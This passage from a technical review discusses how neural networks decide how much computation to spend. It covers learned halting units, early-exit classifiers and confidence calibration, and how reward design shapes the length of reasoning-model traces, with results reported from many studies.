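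λₚ is easier to interpret than τ because it corresponds to a number of steps, and its exact value mattered less. Banino and colleagues tried a range of settings on parity, and PonderNet failed only when λₚ was 0.9, or about one step. When λₚ was 0.1, or ten steps, PonderNet settled at about three steps. Graves's method solved the task at only a few values of τ, and even then the results varied a lot from run to run.

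Banino and colleagues then tested whether the networks could handle harder problems than those in training. Each input had 96 numbers, with 1 to 48 non-zero entries in training and 49 to 96 in the test. PonderNet was almost perfect on the test, while a network using Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet also took about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the easier problems. It had never seen the test inputs, so it can't have memorised a step count for each one. It could have learned that more non-zero entries call for more steps, or learned a procedure that runs until it has processed them all.

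### Photographs, curves and mazes

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) applied Graves's method to image recognition. A residual network is a deep stack of layers in which each group of layers adds a correction to the result so far, so the network can skip later corrections and still have a usable result. The paper's method gave each position in the image its own running total, so computation could stop early over a patch of sky and continue over the bird in front of it.

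The networks spent more computation on objects than on background. On the task of finding and labelling objects in photographs, one version scored 29.04 on the standard accuracy measure, compared with 29.24 for the full network, and its image-processing part used 72 per cent as much computation.

Figurnov and colleagues also compared their maps of computation with records of where 24 people looked in a large set of pictures, and reported that the two matched surprisingly well. But a map that just marks the centre of every picture scored 83.4 per cent as a predictor of where people looked, and combining it with the networks' maps raised this only to 84.6 or 84.7 per cent. In any case, people look at what they find relevant or eye-catching, which need not be what they find difficult.

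Curves and mazes are better for studying difficulty because their length is easy to measure. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added Graves's halting rule to recurrent networks that process images. One task was to determine whether two dots lay on the same curve in a tangle of broken curves. The other was to mark the route through a maze.

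Veerabadran and colleagues trained the networks on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments and on mazes on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 grids, then tested them on longer curves and bigger mazes. The table shows the results for the best network, LocRNN, which they designed with the visual cortex in mind.

| Test | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Curves of 21 segments | 92.9% | 50% |
| Curves of 24 segments | 85.8% | 50% |
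| Mazes on a 19 × 19 grid | 86.8% | 0% |
| Mazes on a 25 × 25 grid | 50.0% | 0% |

Curves of 9 segments typically took four to six steps, and most of the curves of 21 and 24 segments took nine. In the mazes, the number of steps rose with the length of the correct route. These results fit the task-steps account well. If the network extends its trace a little at each step, a longer curve takes more steps, and the halting unit only has to detect that the trace has reached a dot.

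Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a simpler rule on a different recurrent network, halting it when its state had nearly stopped changing. On the longer curves, this network did no better than guessing. They point out that a network's output can be stable at first because it hasn't found anything yet. In a maze, for example, the output may mark no route for the first several steps. Because the two rules ran on different networks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but it does show that a settled state doesn't guarantee that the answer is finished.

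### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, instead of using a fixed stack of different layers, so the number of passes can vary. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of this kind, and one version gave each position in the text its own halting score. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged while the other positions continue.

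They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short stories. The average number of steps per position was 2.3 for questions that depend on one sentence of the story, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. Stories in the last group are also much longer and contain more irrelevant sentences, but length alone doesn't explain the increase, since many positions in those stories halted after one or two steps and only a few ran for longer. However, the number of relevant sentences depends on the task, so a model that recognised the task from its wording and applied a typical number of steps would produce the same averages.

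Looped models have attracted new interest since 2025. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small Universal Transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model used Graves's halting rule, with a limit of 18 steps, and had memory tokens, extra positions it could use as a scratchpad. It always failed without these tokens.

Even with at least eight memory tokens, only 4 of the first 10 runs learned to solve a substantial share of the puzzles. Sapunov traced the failures to the starting value of b in the halting unit. When b starts at 0, scores begin near 0.5, so the network initially stops after two steps, and most runs never learned to take enough steps. Graves had recommended starting with a positive b to prevent very long computations early in training, but this makes the network stop even sooner.

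Graves's equations help explain why such a network gets stuck. They compare each step only with the last one taken, so training a network that stops after two steps gives no information about what a tenth could do. Sapunov set b to −3, which makes the scores start near 0.05. With that setting, all nine runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens succeeded. Figurnov and colleagues had used the same value in their image networks in 2016, because otherwise the last layers in each block got too little training.

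The results were still sensitive to the ponder cost, a training penalty on computation. Without it, successful networks with 16 memory tokens averaged about 17 of the 18 possible steps, so they hardly adapted their computation. In a single run with a small penalty from the start, the network dropped to 3.7 steps and solved 3.8 per cent of the puzzles. When Sapunov phased in the same penalty gradually, the networks averaged 11.4 steps and solved 57 per cent, as many as without the penalty.

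Networks with more memory also took fewer steps. With the gradual penalty, the average fell from 11.6 steps with 8 memory tokens to 8.3 with 64, while accuracy dropped by only about two percentage points. Each size had only one run, but every run used the same puzzles, so the puzzles can't explain the difference.

Sapunov contrasts this model with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two recursive networks from 2025 that solve Sudoku by repeatedly improving a draft answer. After training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4 per cent of new puzzles. Sapunov's model solved only 6 to 8 per cent after similar training, although it had learned the training puzzles almost perfectly. The models differ in several ways, but Sapunov suggests that this repeated improvement may be what helps a network generalise. If so, what a network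 computes in each round may matter more than how it determines when to stop.

### Learned halting and fixed repetition

A network with adaptive computation may beat one that takes a single step per input because it chooses the right number of steps for each input, or only because it takes more steps. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by building a network that repeats every input the same number of times.

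With two repetitions, the fixed network reached 98 per cent accuracy on parity after 22,000 training updates, while the fastest adaptive network needed 53,000. On addition, two repetitions failed, but three, five and eight all worked. Five repetitions took 514,000 updates, compared with 899,000 for the fastest adaptive network. So in these two tasks, much of the benefit that Graves reported could have come from extra computation, regardless of how the network distributed it.

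This shows that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the halting unit has learned anything useful about individual inputs. The adaptive networks may still have responded to difficulty. Graves found that step counts rose with the number of digits, and they may well have done so here too. The fixed network also had an advantage, because the experimenters tried several numbers of repetitions and could see which ones worked.

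Other comparisons give mixed results. Neumann and colleagues trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 82.7 per cent of the time with learned halting, which averaged five steps, and 81.7 per cent with four fixed steps. When they forced the trained adaptive network to use a fixed number of steps, anything from 4 to 20 gave similar accuracy.

Figurnov and colleagues compared image networks that used equal amounts of computation. Networks that halted for the whole image at once did worse than fixed-depth networks at three of the four computation penalties tested. Networks that halted separately at each position did about as well as fixed-depth networks on images of the training size and better on larger ones.

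Dehghani and colleagues found an advantage for learned halting on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The adaptive model averaged 8.2 steps, so they also trained models with eight and nine fixed steps to check that its advantage didn't come only from more computation. Both fixed-step models had worse perplexity, meaning they gave the right word a lower probability on average, but all three models picked the right word about equally often.

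| Task | Learned halting | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (Fojo and colleagues) | Solved after 53,000 updates | Solved after 22,000 (2 steps) |
| Addition (Fojo and colleagues) | Solved after 899,000 updates | Solved after 514,000 (5 steps) |
| Sentence pairs (Neumann and colleagues) | 82.7% correct | 81.7% correct (4 steps) |
| Photographs, whole-image halting, one price (Figurnov and colleagues) | 75.1% correct | 75.7% correct (equal computation) |
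| Last word of a passage (Dehghani and colleagues) | Perplexity 142 | Perplexity 202 (8 steps) |
| Sudoku (Sapunov) | 56.9% correct | 53.4% correct (18 steps) |

When learned halting improves results, the cause may be something other than good timing. Sapunov's three adaptive runs all solved 56 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, whereas the three fixed runs solved 45, 52 and 63 per cent. Sapunov attributes the adaptive runs' consistency to blending the states from every step, which smooths out the quirks of any one state. This is plausible, because the adaptive networks used nearly all 18 steps anyway. Neumann and colleagues also credit blending for a small rise in accuracy when their network returned to its own halting rule. Dehghani and colleagues suspect that halting acted as a regulariser on LAMBADA, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

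### What the halting unit detects

Training pushes the halting unit to predict, from the current state, whether more steps are worthwhile. At least three kinds of information could help with this prediction. The state might show that the work is complete, as when a trace reaches the end of a curve. It might contain a feature of the input, such as its length, that was associated with long computation during training. Or it might contain a sign that the current answer is still wrong.

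The results on addition and curve tracing fit the first two possibilities. Neither possibility requires the network to represent its chance of success, just as a calculator can stop when it runs out of columns without representing its own.

The evidence that the halting unit responds to remaining error is weaker. In Graves's text task, the network took extra steps at full stops, where the next character was obvious, and none at ID numbers, where its error was high. On parity, networks trained with a high time penalty made more mistakes as the inputs got harder but didn't take more steps. A halting unit that measured error would have behaved differently in both tasks. A unit that estimated how much extra steps would reduce the error might have behaved this way, since extra steps can't help predict a random digit and a high penalty can outweigh the benefit of useful steps. But a unit that had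 only learned which kinds of input benefit from extra steps might have behaved the same way.

The self-estimate account can't be tested on Graves's method in the obvious way, by repeating the same problem many times, because a trained network always takes the same number of steps on the same input. PonderNet's step count can vary between runs, but only because a random draw decides when it stops. The state and the probability of stopping at each step are the same in every run, so a longer run isn't a sign of greater doubt.

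A better test would change the network's state partway through. An experimenter could wait until a Sudoku network has nearly finished, then alter its state so that one row contains two sevens. If the halting unit detects errors, its scores should fall and the network should run for longer. If its scores depend instead on the type of puzzle or the number of steps so far, the network should stop at about the usual time. Even a positive result would not show whether the unit estimates the chance of success or only detects that a row breaks the rules.

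These networks also cannot adjust their effort to the stakes or to time pressure. The experimenter sets the penalty for each step before training, and it is the same for every input. After training, nothing in the input indicates that one problem matters more than another or that time is short. To make a network faster or slower, the experimenter has to change its halting rule or retrain it.

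## Early-exit networks that stop when a prediction looks confident

An early-exit network makes a prediction partway through its layers and stops if the prediction looks confident enough. The amount of computation therefore depends by design on the network's own confidence, whereas a learned halting unit can respond to anything in the network's state. Whether the network's confidence is reliable remains an open question.

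### Classifiers at intermediate layers

An image-recognition network normally ends in a classifier, a small part that turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for each class, such as cat or dog. An early-exit network has classifiers on earlier layers too. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, trained all the classifiers together by minimising a weighted sum of their errors.

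BranchyNet uses entropy to measure confidence:

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the probability of a class and the sum runs over all the classes. As *DistrEE* (2025) explains, entropy is high when the classes have similar probabilities and low when one class stands out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a network chooses among three classes and stops when the entropy of its prediction is below 0.5 nats. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, so the network stops. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, so it continues to the next exit. If 70 per cent of inputs leave at layer 4 of a 12-layer network and the rest go through every layer, the average input goes through (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 12) = 6.4 layers.

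How much time this saves depends on the task. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, 94 per cent of images left at the first exit. The network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor and was just as accurate. In a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, 45 per cent of images went through every layer. It ran 1.9 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent. A person usually sets the threshold. Teerapittayanon and colleagues tried many values and chose one that gave a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

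### Waiting for the layers to agree

*BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the entropy test with agreement between successive classifiers, so a single overconfident classifier can't stop the network. The method, PABEE, keeps a counter that goes up by one whenever a classifier predicts the same class as the previous one and returns to zero otherwise. The network stops when the counter reaches a set number, called the patience. With a patience of 2, the predictions cat, dog, dog, dog would stop the network at the fourth layer.

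Zhou and colleagues tested this on ALBERT, a 12-layer language model, with a patience of 6. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1, and the model ran 1.57 times as fast. This patience setting prevents any input from exiting before layer 7. If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up implies an average of about 7.6 layers, so most inputs apparently exited almost as soon as the rule allowed. The gain may therefore come more from skipping the last few layers than from giving each input the number of layers it needs.

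Agreement between classifiers can also be misleading. Each classifier uses the output of the layers below it, so several in a row can make the same mistake. Similarly, a maze network's output can be stable before the network has found a route.

### A limit on the loss of quality

A language model makes a prediction for every token, so it can exit at a different layer each time. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, CALM, and tests it on a model with an eight-layer decoder. When a token exits early, the model copies the token's state into the skipped layers, because later tokens need to refer to those layers.

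They compared three measures of confidence. The first was the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The second was the similarity between the states before and after a layer, which shows whether the state has settled. The third came from a small classifier they trained to predict whether the current layer's choice of token would match the final layer's.

The probability gap generally allowed the earliest exits, but measuring it requires the model to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each check. In one test on news summaries, the model used 5.73 layers per token instead of 8 but did more than twice as much arithmetic. It still ran faster because the computer could do the check while working on the next layer.

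CALM also puts a statistical limit on the loss of quality. The user chooses a tolerance, which is how much the early-exit output may differ from the full model's on average. Schuster and colleagues ran both versions on a set of sample prompts. They started with a strict confidence threshold and lowered it in steps as long as a statistical test indicated that the average difference was within the tolerance. This procedure finds an acceptable threshold at least 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the average number of layers used per token with the probability-gap measure. The last column is for an ideal test that always exits at the earliest layer whose choice matches the last layer's.

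| Task | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.25 | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 | 2.62 | 1.5 |
| English to French | 3.35 | 1.76 | 1.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.2 |

The gap between the strict tolerance and the ideal test shows how much computation an imperfect measure of confidence can waste. On news summaries, the first or second layer usually predicted the right token, but the probabilities didn't make this clear until much later.

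Schuster and colleagues also lowered the threshold as the output got longer, because a mistake in an early token can affect every token after it. This looks a little like the falling standard that Ackerman found in people, but the engineers chose the schedule, and the threshold falls from one token to the next, not during the processing of a single token.

*Fast yet Safe* (2024) applies a similar kind of risk control to image networks, and how much earlier they exit depends heavily on how risk is defined. With one definition, the average exit came 3.9 per cent earlier at a permitted risk of 0.01 and 37.4 per cent earlier at 0.1. With another, it came 63.3 per cent earlier even at 0.01.

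All these limits apply to averages, and CALM's assumes that new prompts resemble the sample. An individual answer can still be badly wrong.

### Confident mistakes

Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on the correct answer. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong class, the entropy is still 0.39, and the network exits at the same layer as it would if that class were correct.

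The method therefore depends on how often confident predictions are wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but only 80 per cent are right, and another 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 per cent are right. The error is (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.06. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) warns that overconfident exits make a network stop too soon, which lowers its accuracy.

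Confident mistakes are common. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) examined a standard image network that made 4,135 errors on a test with 200 classes. The network was more confident in 24 per cent of these errors than in its average correct answer. This figure is for the final layer, so confidence is not a reliable sign of being right even when the whole network runs.

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, found the same problem at an intermediate exit of MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits. Many images that the network misclassified there had low uncertainty scores, so a threshold on these scores would have stopped processing them when they needed more computation.

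To fix this, they treat the weights in each classifier as uncertain. They average the predictions from many plausible sets of weights, which lowers confidence when those sets disagree, and then mix in the predictions from earlier exits. At the second-to-last exit, this made wrong predictions less confident and raised accuracy from 69.1 to 70.9 per cent.

Kaya and colleagues used disagreement between exits differently, adding up how far the final prediction differed from each earlier one. Only 5.5 per cent of the errors had less disagreement than the average correct answer. This makes disagreement a better warning of error than confidence, but it can't save computation, because calculating it requires running the whole network.

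### Predictions that get worse with depth

Early exit would be simpler if each layer improved on the one before. Kaya and colleagues tested whether this happens by attaching six classifiers to trained image networks, at points between 15 and 90 per cent of the way through the computation. They could freeze the original network and train only the new classifiers, which showed what the network could already recognise at each depth without changing its final answers.

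Overthinking here means that a network keeps computing after an early classifier has found the right answer. Often this only wastes computation. On the easiest set of photographs, which had ten classes, 95 per cent of images didn't need the full network.

In other cases, a correct early prediction turns into a wrong final one. On the test with 200 classes, the full network got 59 per cent of images right. For another 16 per cent, at least one earlier classifier was right but the final one was wrong. Such cases made up as many as half of all errors across the networks studied. Some of these early successes may be luck, since seven classifiers have seven chances to pick the right class. But some of the errors have a recognisable cause. In one picture, the first classifier correctly identified a banana from its general shape, but the last relied on details near the exposed top and chose ice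 cream.

A confidence threshold preserves only some of the correct early predictions that the network later gets wrong. These predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. A threshold high enough to prevent early exits on most wrong predictions would therefore also prevent them on most of these correct ones.

A network can become more confident as it becomes less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues tested ALBERT on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the entropy of its predictions kept falling with depth, indicating greater confidence, but the error rate rose after layer 10.

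Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, tracked MSDNet's predictions for individual photographs from one exit to the next. Average accuracy rose at every exit, but for about 25 per cent of the photographs the probability of the correct class fell by at least 0.5 at some point. For about 30 per cent, the network's answer changed from right to wrong. For one photograph, the probability of the correct class was about 0.75 at the second exit, nearly zero at the fourth, about 0.80 at the fifth and sixth, and nearly zero again at the last.

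Jazbec and colleagues wanted a network that could be interrupted at any moment without losing a good answer, so they combined the exits. In the strictest version, a class remains a candidate only if every exit so far has voted for it. As other classes drop out, the probability of any class that survives to the end can only rise. The strict version lowered accuracy considerably, so they replaced the yes-or-no votes with graded ones. Steadier confidence isn't always more justified, because a wrong class that survives every vote gains probability in the same way.

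### Inputs that no layer gets right

A well-calibrated network can still waste effort. In a task with two equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.5 is right half the time, so it is calibrated on average, but its confidence can't separate easy images from hard ones. A more accurate classifier, if it is well calibrated, has low confidence in its answers to images that no layer can recognise, so these images go through the whole network. Based on the value of computation, they should exit early, because the later layers don't help.

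In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore changed what the stopping test predicts. They defined stopping as correct if the network's current answer is right or if no later exit would be right. They trained a small extra network at each exit to estimate the probability that either condition holds, using the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the probabilities of the same classes at earlier exits.

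The table shows their results for MSDNet on photographs in 100 classes, with the network limited to an average of a quarter or half of its full computation.

| Stopping test | Correct, quarter budget | Correct, half budget | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 71.38% | 75.01% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated confidence | 71.92% | 75.30% | 0.02 |
| Predicted benefit of stopping | 73.27% | 75.66% | 0.15 |

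The new test gave the best accuracy despite its high calibration error. Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made a calibrated network overconfident, which improved its balance of accuracy and computation. Calibration error is therefore a poor measure of how well a network allocates its computation.

This test is closer to effort regulation than a plain confidence threshold is, because it estimates whether further computation would help. But it doesn't fully account for how much computation that would take. As Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge, it treats a correct answer at the next exit the same as one that only the last exit would reach.

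### Early exits in current language models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, examined whether language models can still exit early without special training. (Cutting a written reasoning trace short is a different technique that saves tokens, not layers.) Their test used the similarity between each layer's scores for the next token and the last layer's, information that no working system would have. For each model, they looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

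| Model | Layers skipped, multiple-choice knowledge questions | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

In most of the newer models, the layers' outputs came to resemble the final layer's only near the end of the network. Training seems to be part of the reason. Wei and colleagues compared copies of one model, Pythia, saved at different stages of training and found that the middle layers became less like the last one as training progressed. Larger models generally had more potential for early exits than smaller ones in the same family.

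They also found that the similarity between a layer's state and the final state varied little across inputs. How quickly a model approaches its final state seems to depend mostly on the model and only a little on the token, so an early-exit rule has little variation to exploit.

These figures are much lower than CALM's ideal test would suggest, but the two studies differ in their models and their tests. Schuster and colleagues had trained every layer to predict the next token, whereas Wei and colleagues used models as released, and they note that further training or added classifiers can improve early exits. CALM's ideal test also required only the top token to match, while Wei and colleagues required the scores as a whole to be similar, so a layer could rank the right token first and still fail. Their results are good evidence that early exit no longer works well as a simple addition to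 most released models, but they don't set a firm upper limit on what it could save.

### Exit depth and human reaction times

Some researchers have asked whether these networks also use more computation on the images that take people longer. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) compared people with MSDNet on small photographs with added visual noise. By the study's measure, people were only 0.6 per cent as efficient as the network at recognising pictures in noise. When the researchers adjusted the noise so that both were about equally accurate, people's accuracy rose with time much as the network's rose with computation. However, the two curves could match even if different photographs were hard for people and for the network.

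*SATBench* (Subramanian, 2022) collected more data, from 148 people, and compared them with four networks on eight tasks. A beep sounded at a fixed delay after each picture appeared, and an answer counted only if it came close to the beep. People were more accurate when the beep came later. Subramanian compared the shapes of the human and network curves and how well they matched for each category of object, and judged cascaded networks to be a promising model of human reaction time. Because the beep determined when people answered, the experiment measured what they can do in a given time and couldn't show how they decide that they have looked for long enough.

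*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) instead compares individual images, using reaction times from 514,200 human trials in which people answered when they were ready. The time a network used on each photograph was positively correlated with the median human reaction time. Among the fastest 60 per cent of images, the rank correlation was 0.150, so the order of the network's times accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the order of the human times. This figure understates the match over the full set, because restricting the range of times weakens a correlation. The human times, typically one to two seconds, also include finding the right label among ten and clicking on it, which probably took about a second.

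Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people and networks decide to stop in the same way. A blurred photograph could slow both down because it gives them poor evidence, just as the unclear dots slowed their viewer.

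## How reasoning models come to write more on some problems than on others

A reasoning model ends its reasoning trace by producing an end-of-thinking marker, which *ESTAR* (2026) treats as a token drawn like any other. The model has no halting unit or confidence threshold, so the length of the trace depends on how likely the marker is at each point.

### A small chance of stopping at every token

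If the marker has a constant 1 in 500 chance of coming next, the average trace will be 500 tokens long. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the average will be 5,000 tokens. The wording of the prompt could be enough to give a model the higher chance on school arithmetic and the lower one on olympiad problems. The model would then write ten times as much on the olympiad problems without estimating how hard any of them was.

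A constant chance of stopping at each token also produces a wide spread of lengths. If that chance is 1 in 500, about one trace in ten ends within 50 tokens and one in twenty runs past 1,500, so two runs on the same question can differ thirtyfold by luck. Anyone comparing repeated runs to see whether the longer ones reflect doubt has to allow for this random variation.

In a real model, the chance of writing the end marker changes as the trace grows, because each token's probability depends on the question and everything the model has written so far. The marker is presumably very unlikely in the middle of a sentence. If paragraphs were 50 tokens long and the marker could appear only at the end of each one, with a 1 in 10 chance each time, the average trace would again be 500 tokens. The chance might also jump once the model has written down or checked an answer. Length would then depend on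 how the work goes, though still not necessarily on any estimate of success.

Researchers have used the marker's probability to cut traces short. *ThinkBrake* (2025) compares it with the probability of the most likely next token and inserts the marker when the gap is small, on the idea that the gap narrows as useful reasoning ends. *SyncThink* (2026) does something similar with the marker's rank among the candidate tokens.

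The model's internal state also contains information about how much it has left to write. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded this state at each paragraph break while models solved 600 mathematics problems, and fitted a linear formula to predict the remaining length from it. The predictions were also close on new problems. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent difficulty. But a state that affects when the model stops would carry some information about remaining length even if it did not represent difficulty.

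### What a reward for correct answers does to length

DeepSeek's reward has no term for length, but training can still change the length of a model's attempts when longer or shorter ones succeed more often. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, eight of about 1,000 tokens and eight of about 4,000, and that one short attempt and five long ones are right. The advantage formula gives each right attempt +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, for a total of +4.1 across the long attempts and −4.1 across the short ones. Training therefore strengthens whatever the long attempts have in common, including continuing where the short ones stopped.

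When most of the long attempts at a problem have lost track of the problem, training favours the short ones. After training on many problems, including some that favoured long attempts, the model may write more on the kinds of problems where length helped, whatever cue it uses to recognise them.

The way training adjusts a model can affect the length of its answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formula, which averages each attempt's adjustment over its tokens. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. For example, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000.

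DeepSeek's model wrote more as it trained, but Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, wrote less after He and colleagues trained it further with a reward for correctness alone. Its average response on four sets of mathematics problems fell from 11,078 tokens to 7,767, while accuracy rose from 52.7 to 54.8 per cent. However, the training run capped responses at 6,144 tokens. An attempt that hit the cap before reaching an answer presumably earned nothing, so the cap may have indirectly penalised length.

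### Charging for length

Engineers who want shorter traces can subtract a charge from the reward. The simple version that He and colleagues tested is

reward = y − L / L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the attempt and L_max is the cap. With a cap of 6,144 tokens, a right answer earns 0.75 if it takes 1,536 tokens and 0.25 if it takes 4,608. If all the attempts at a problem are wrong, they differ only in length, so the shortest failure gets the best score. Training then favours giving up quickly on problems the model can't solve, which is sensible, but it would equally discourage the occasional long attempt that might have found a way in.

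At first, this penalty on length made Qwen3-4B write less without losing accuracy. Later in training, its average length began to rise again, mostly because its wrong answers were getting longer. He et al. conjecture that too much compression had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. When they rewarded length instead, the traces grew, but the later growth tended to come with more repetition.

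Another fault of a fixed penalty per token is that it falls most heavily on problems that need long solutions, as Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *e1*. If the penalty is 0.0001 points per token, a 500-token answer loses 0.05 points and a 10,000-token answer loses a whole point, as much as a correct answer earns. Graves's ponder cost had the same effect when he set it too high.

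Some later methods vary the length penalty with difficulty. The adaptive length penalty of Xiang and colleagues, for example, is larger on problems that the model usually solves. Training of this kind deliberately links length to the model's own solve rate. The training program computes that rate by sampling many attempts and checking them against known answers. But the finished model has no solve rate for a new question, so it has to rely on cues in the question or in its own work.

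### Choosing whether to reason at all

Another approach is to train the model to choose between reasoning first and answering immediately. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce this choice to a single token in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*. If the model produces a single line break after the marker that opens the reasoning section, it goes on to reason; if it produces a double line break, the section closes immediately.

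They first trained models on their own correct answers in both styles. In the reinforcement learning stage, they forced half of the attempts at each question into each style and rewarded every attempt according to how many in its half were right. This stage adjusted only the probability of the first token. They also gave direct answers a small bonus, but as published it should have almost no effect, because the method rescales the rewards separately for each style, which cancels any constant factor. The rescaled reward depends on how well a style does on one question compared with the other questions in the batch.

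Even before the reinforcement learning stage, the first token's probability gave some indication of which problems the model could solve without reasoning. Kim and colleagues gave a small model 500 mathematics problems and let it answer directly whenever the probability of a double break was at least 0.75. It answered 62 directly and got 93.6 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent when it always reasoned. With a threshold of 0.70, it answered 155 directly and overall accuracy dropped to 82.2 per cent.

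The model makes this choice before writing any reasoning, so the choice can depend only on the prompt, not on monitoring of the work. The model may have learned which mode to use for each kind of question, or it may base the choice on an estimate of its chance of success that it forms as it reads the prompt.

Training doesn't always teach a model to decide whether to reason based on the question. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that a model able to answer with or without reasoning soon stopped reasoning on all questions, however complex, when trained with the standard reinforcement learning method. Forcing the model to reason on half its attempts and answer directly on the other half, as Kim and colleagues did, prevents this during training.

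### Asking for a share of the usual effort

A user who asks for a fixed number of tokens has to guess how hard the problem is. Kleinman and colleagues therefore trained a model called e1 to respond to requests for a relative amount of effort. Each training question ended with a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort."

The model attempted each question 16 times, and the training program multiplied the average length of the correct attempts by 2.5. An attempt earned a reward only if it was correct and shorter than the requested percentage of that figure. If the correct attempts averaged 2,000 tokens, the limit was 5,000 tokens at 100 per cent effort and 1,000 at 20 per cent, the lowest setting. On a harder problem where they averaged 4,000, both limits doubled. The model could therefore shorten its work on easy problems without losing all reward on hard ones. The limits also tightened during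 training, because shorter correct answers lowered the average.

At the start of training, the sentence about effort made no difference. By the end, higher percentages generally led to longer traces and more right answers. The model solved one problem about bags of coins at both 50 and 100 per cent effort, using 224 tokens at the lower setting and 1,183 at the higher. Across models of several sizes, e1 matched the accuracy of the original models with about a quarter to a half of the tokens.

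Kleinman and colleagues also sorted problems by how often the model solved them. At full effort, a small version of e1 used about 20 per cent of its tokens on the easier half of the problems, so a problem in the harder half got about four times as many on average. A larger version saved tokens on the easier problems only at 70 per cent effort and above. At lower settings, it wrote far less and made more mistakes.

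One variation bears directly on effort regulation. Instead of a percentage, the prompt gave the number of points, from 1 to 5, that a correct answer would earn. With e1's reward, where more points meant a looser length limit, the model learned to write more for more points. Kleinman and colleagues then tried a reward closer to the value of computation:

reward = y − (λ / points) × tokens.

Under this reward, the penalty per token is smaller relative to the reward for a correct answer when more points are at stake. With λ at 0.0001, the model wrote shorter traces, but their length didn't depend on the points. With λ at 0.001, the model did respond to the points, but only within a narrow range and with traces of under 2,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a model can have an incentive to adjust to the stakes and still not learn to, but it used only one small model, so it doesn't rule out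 this kind of reward. Where e1 responded to points, its training had tied them to length limits, so a number of points worked much as a percentage did.

### Changing length only where it helps

He and colleagues question the assumption behind many of these methods that harder problems need longer reasoning. They had models answer each question 64 times and compared accuracy at different lengths. On questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer ones. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. These are correlations within each question, and some traces may have been long because the attempt had already gone wrong.

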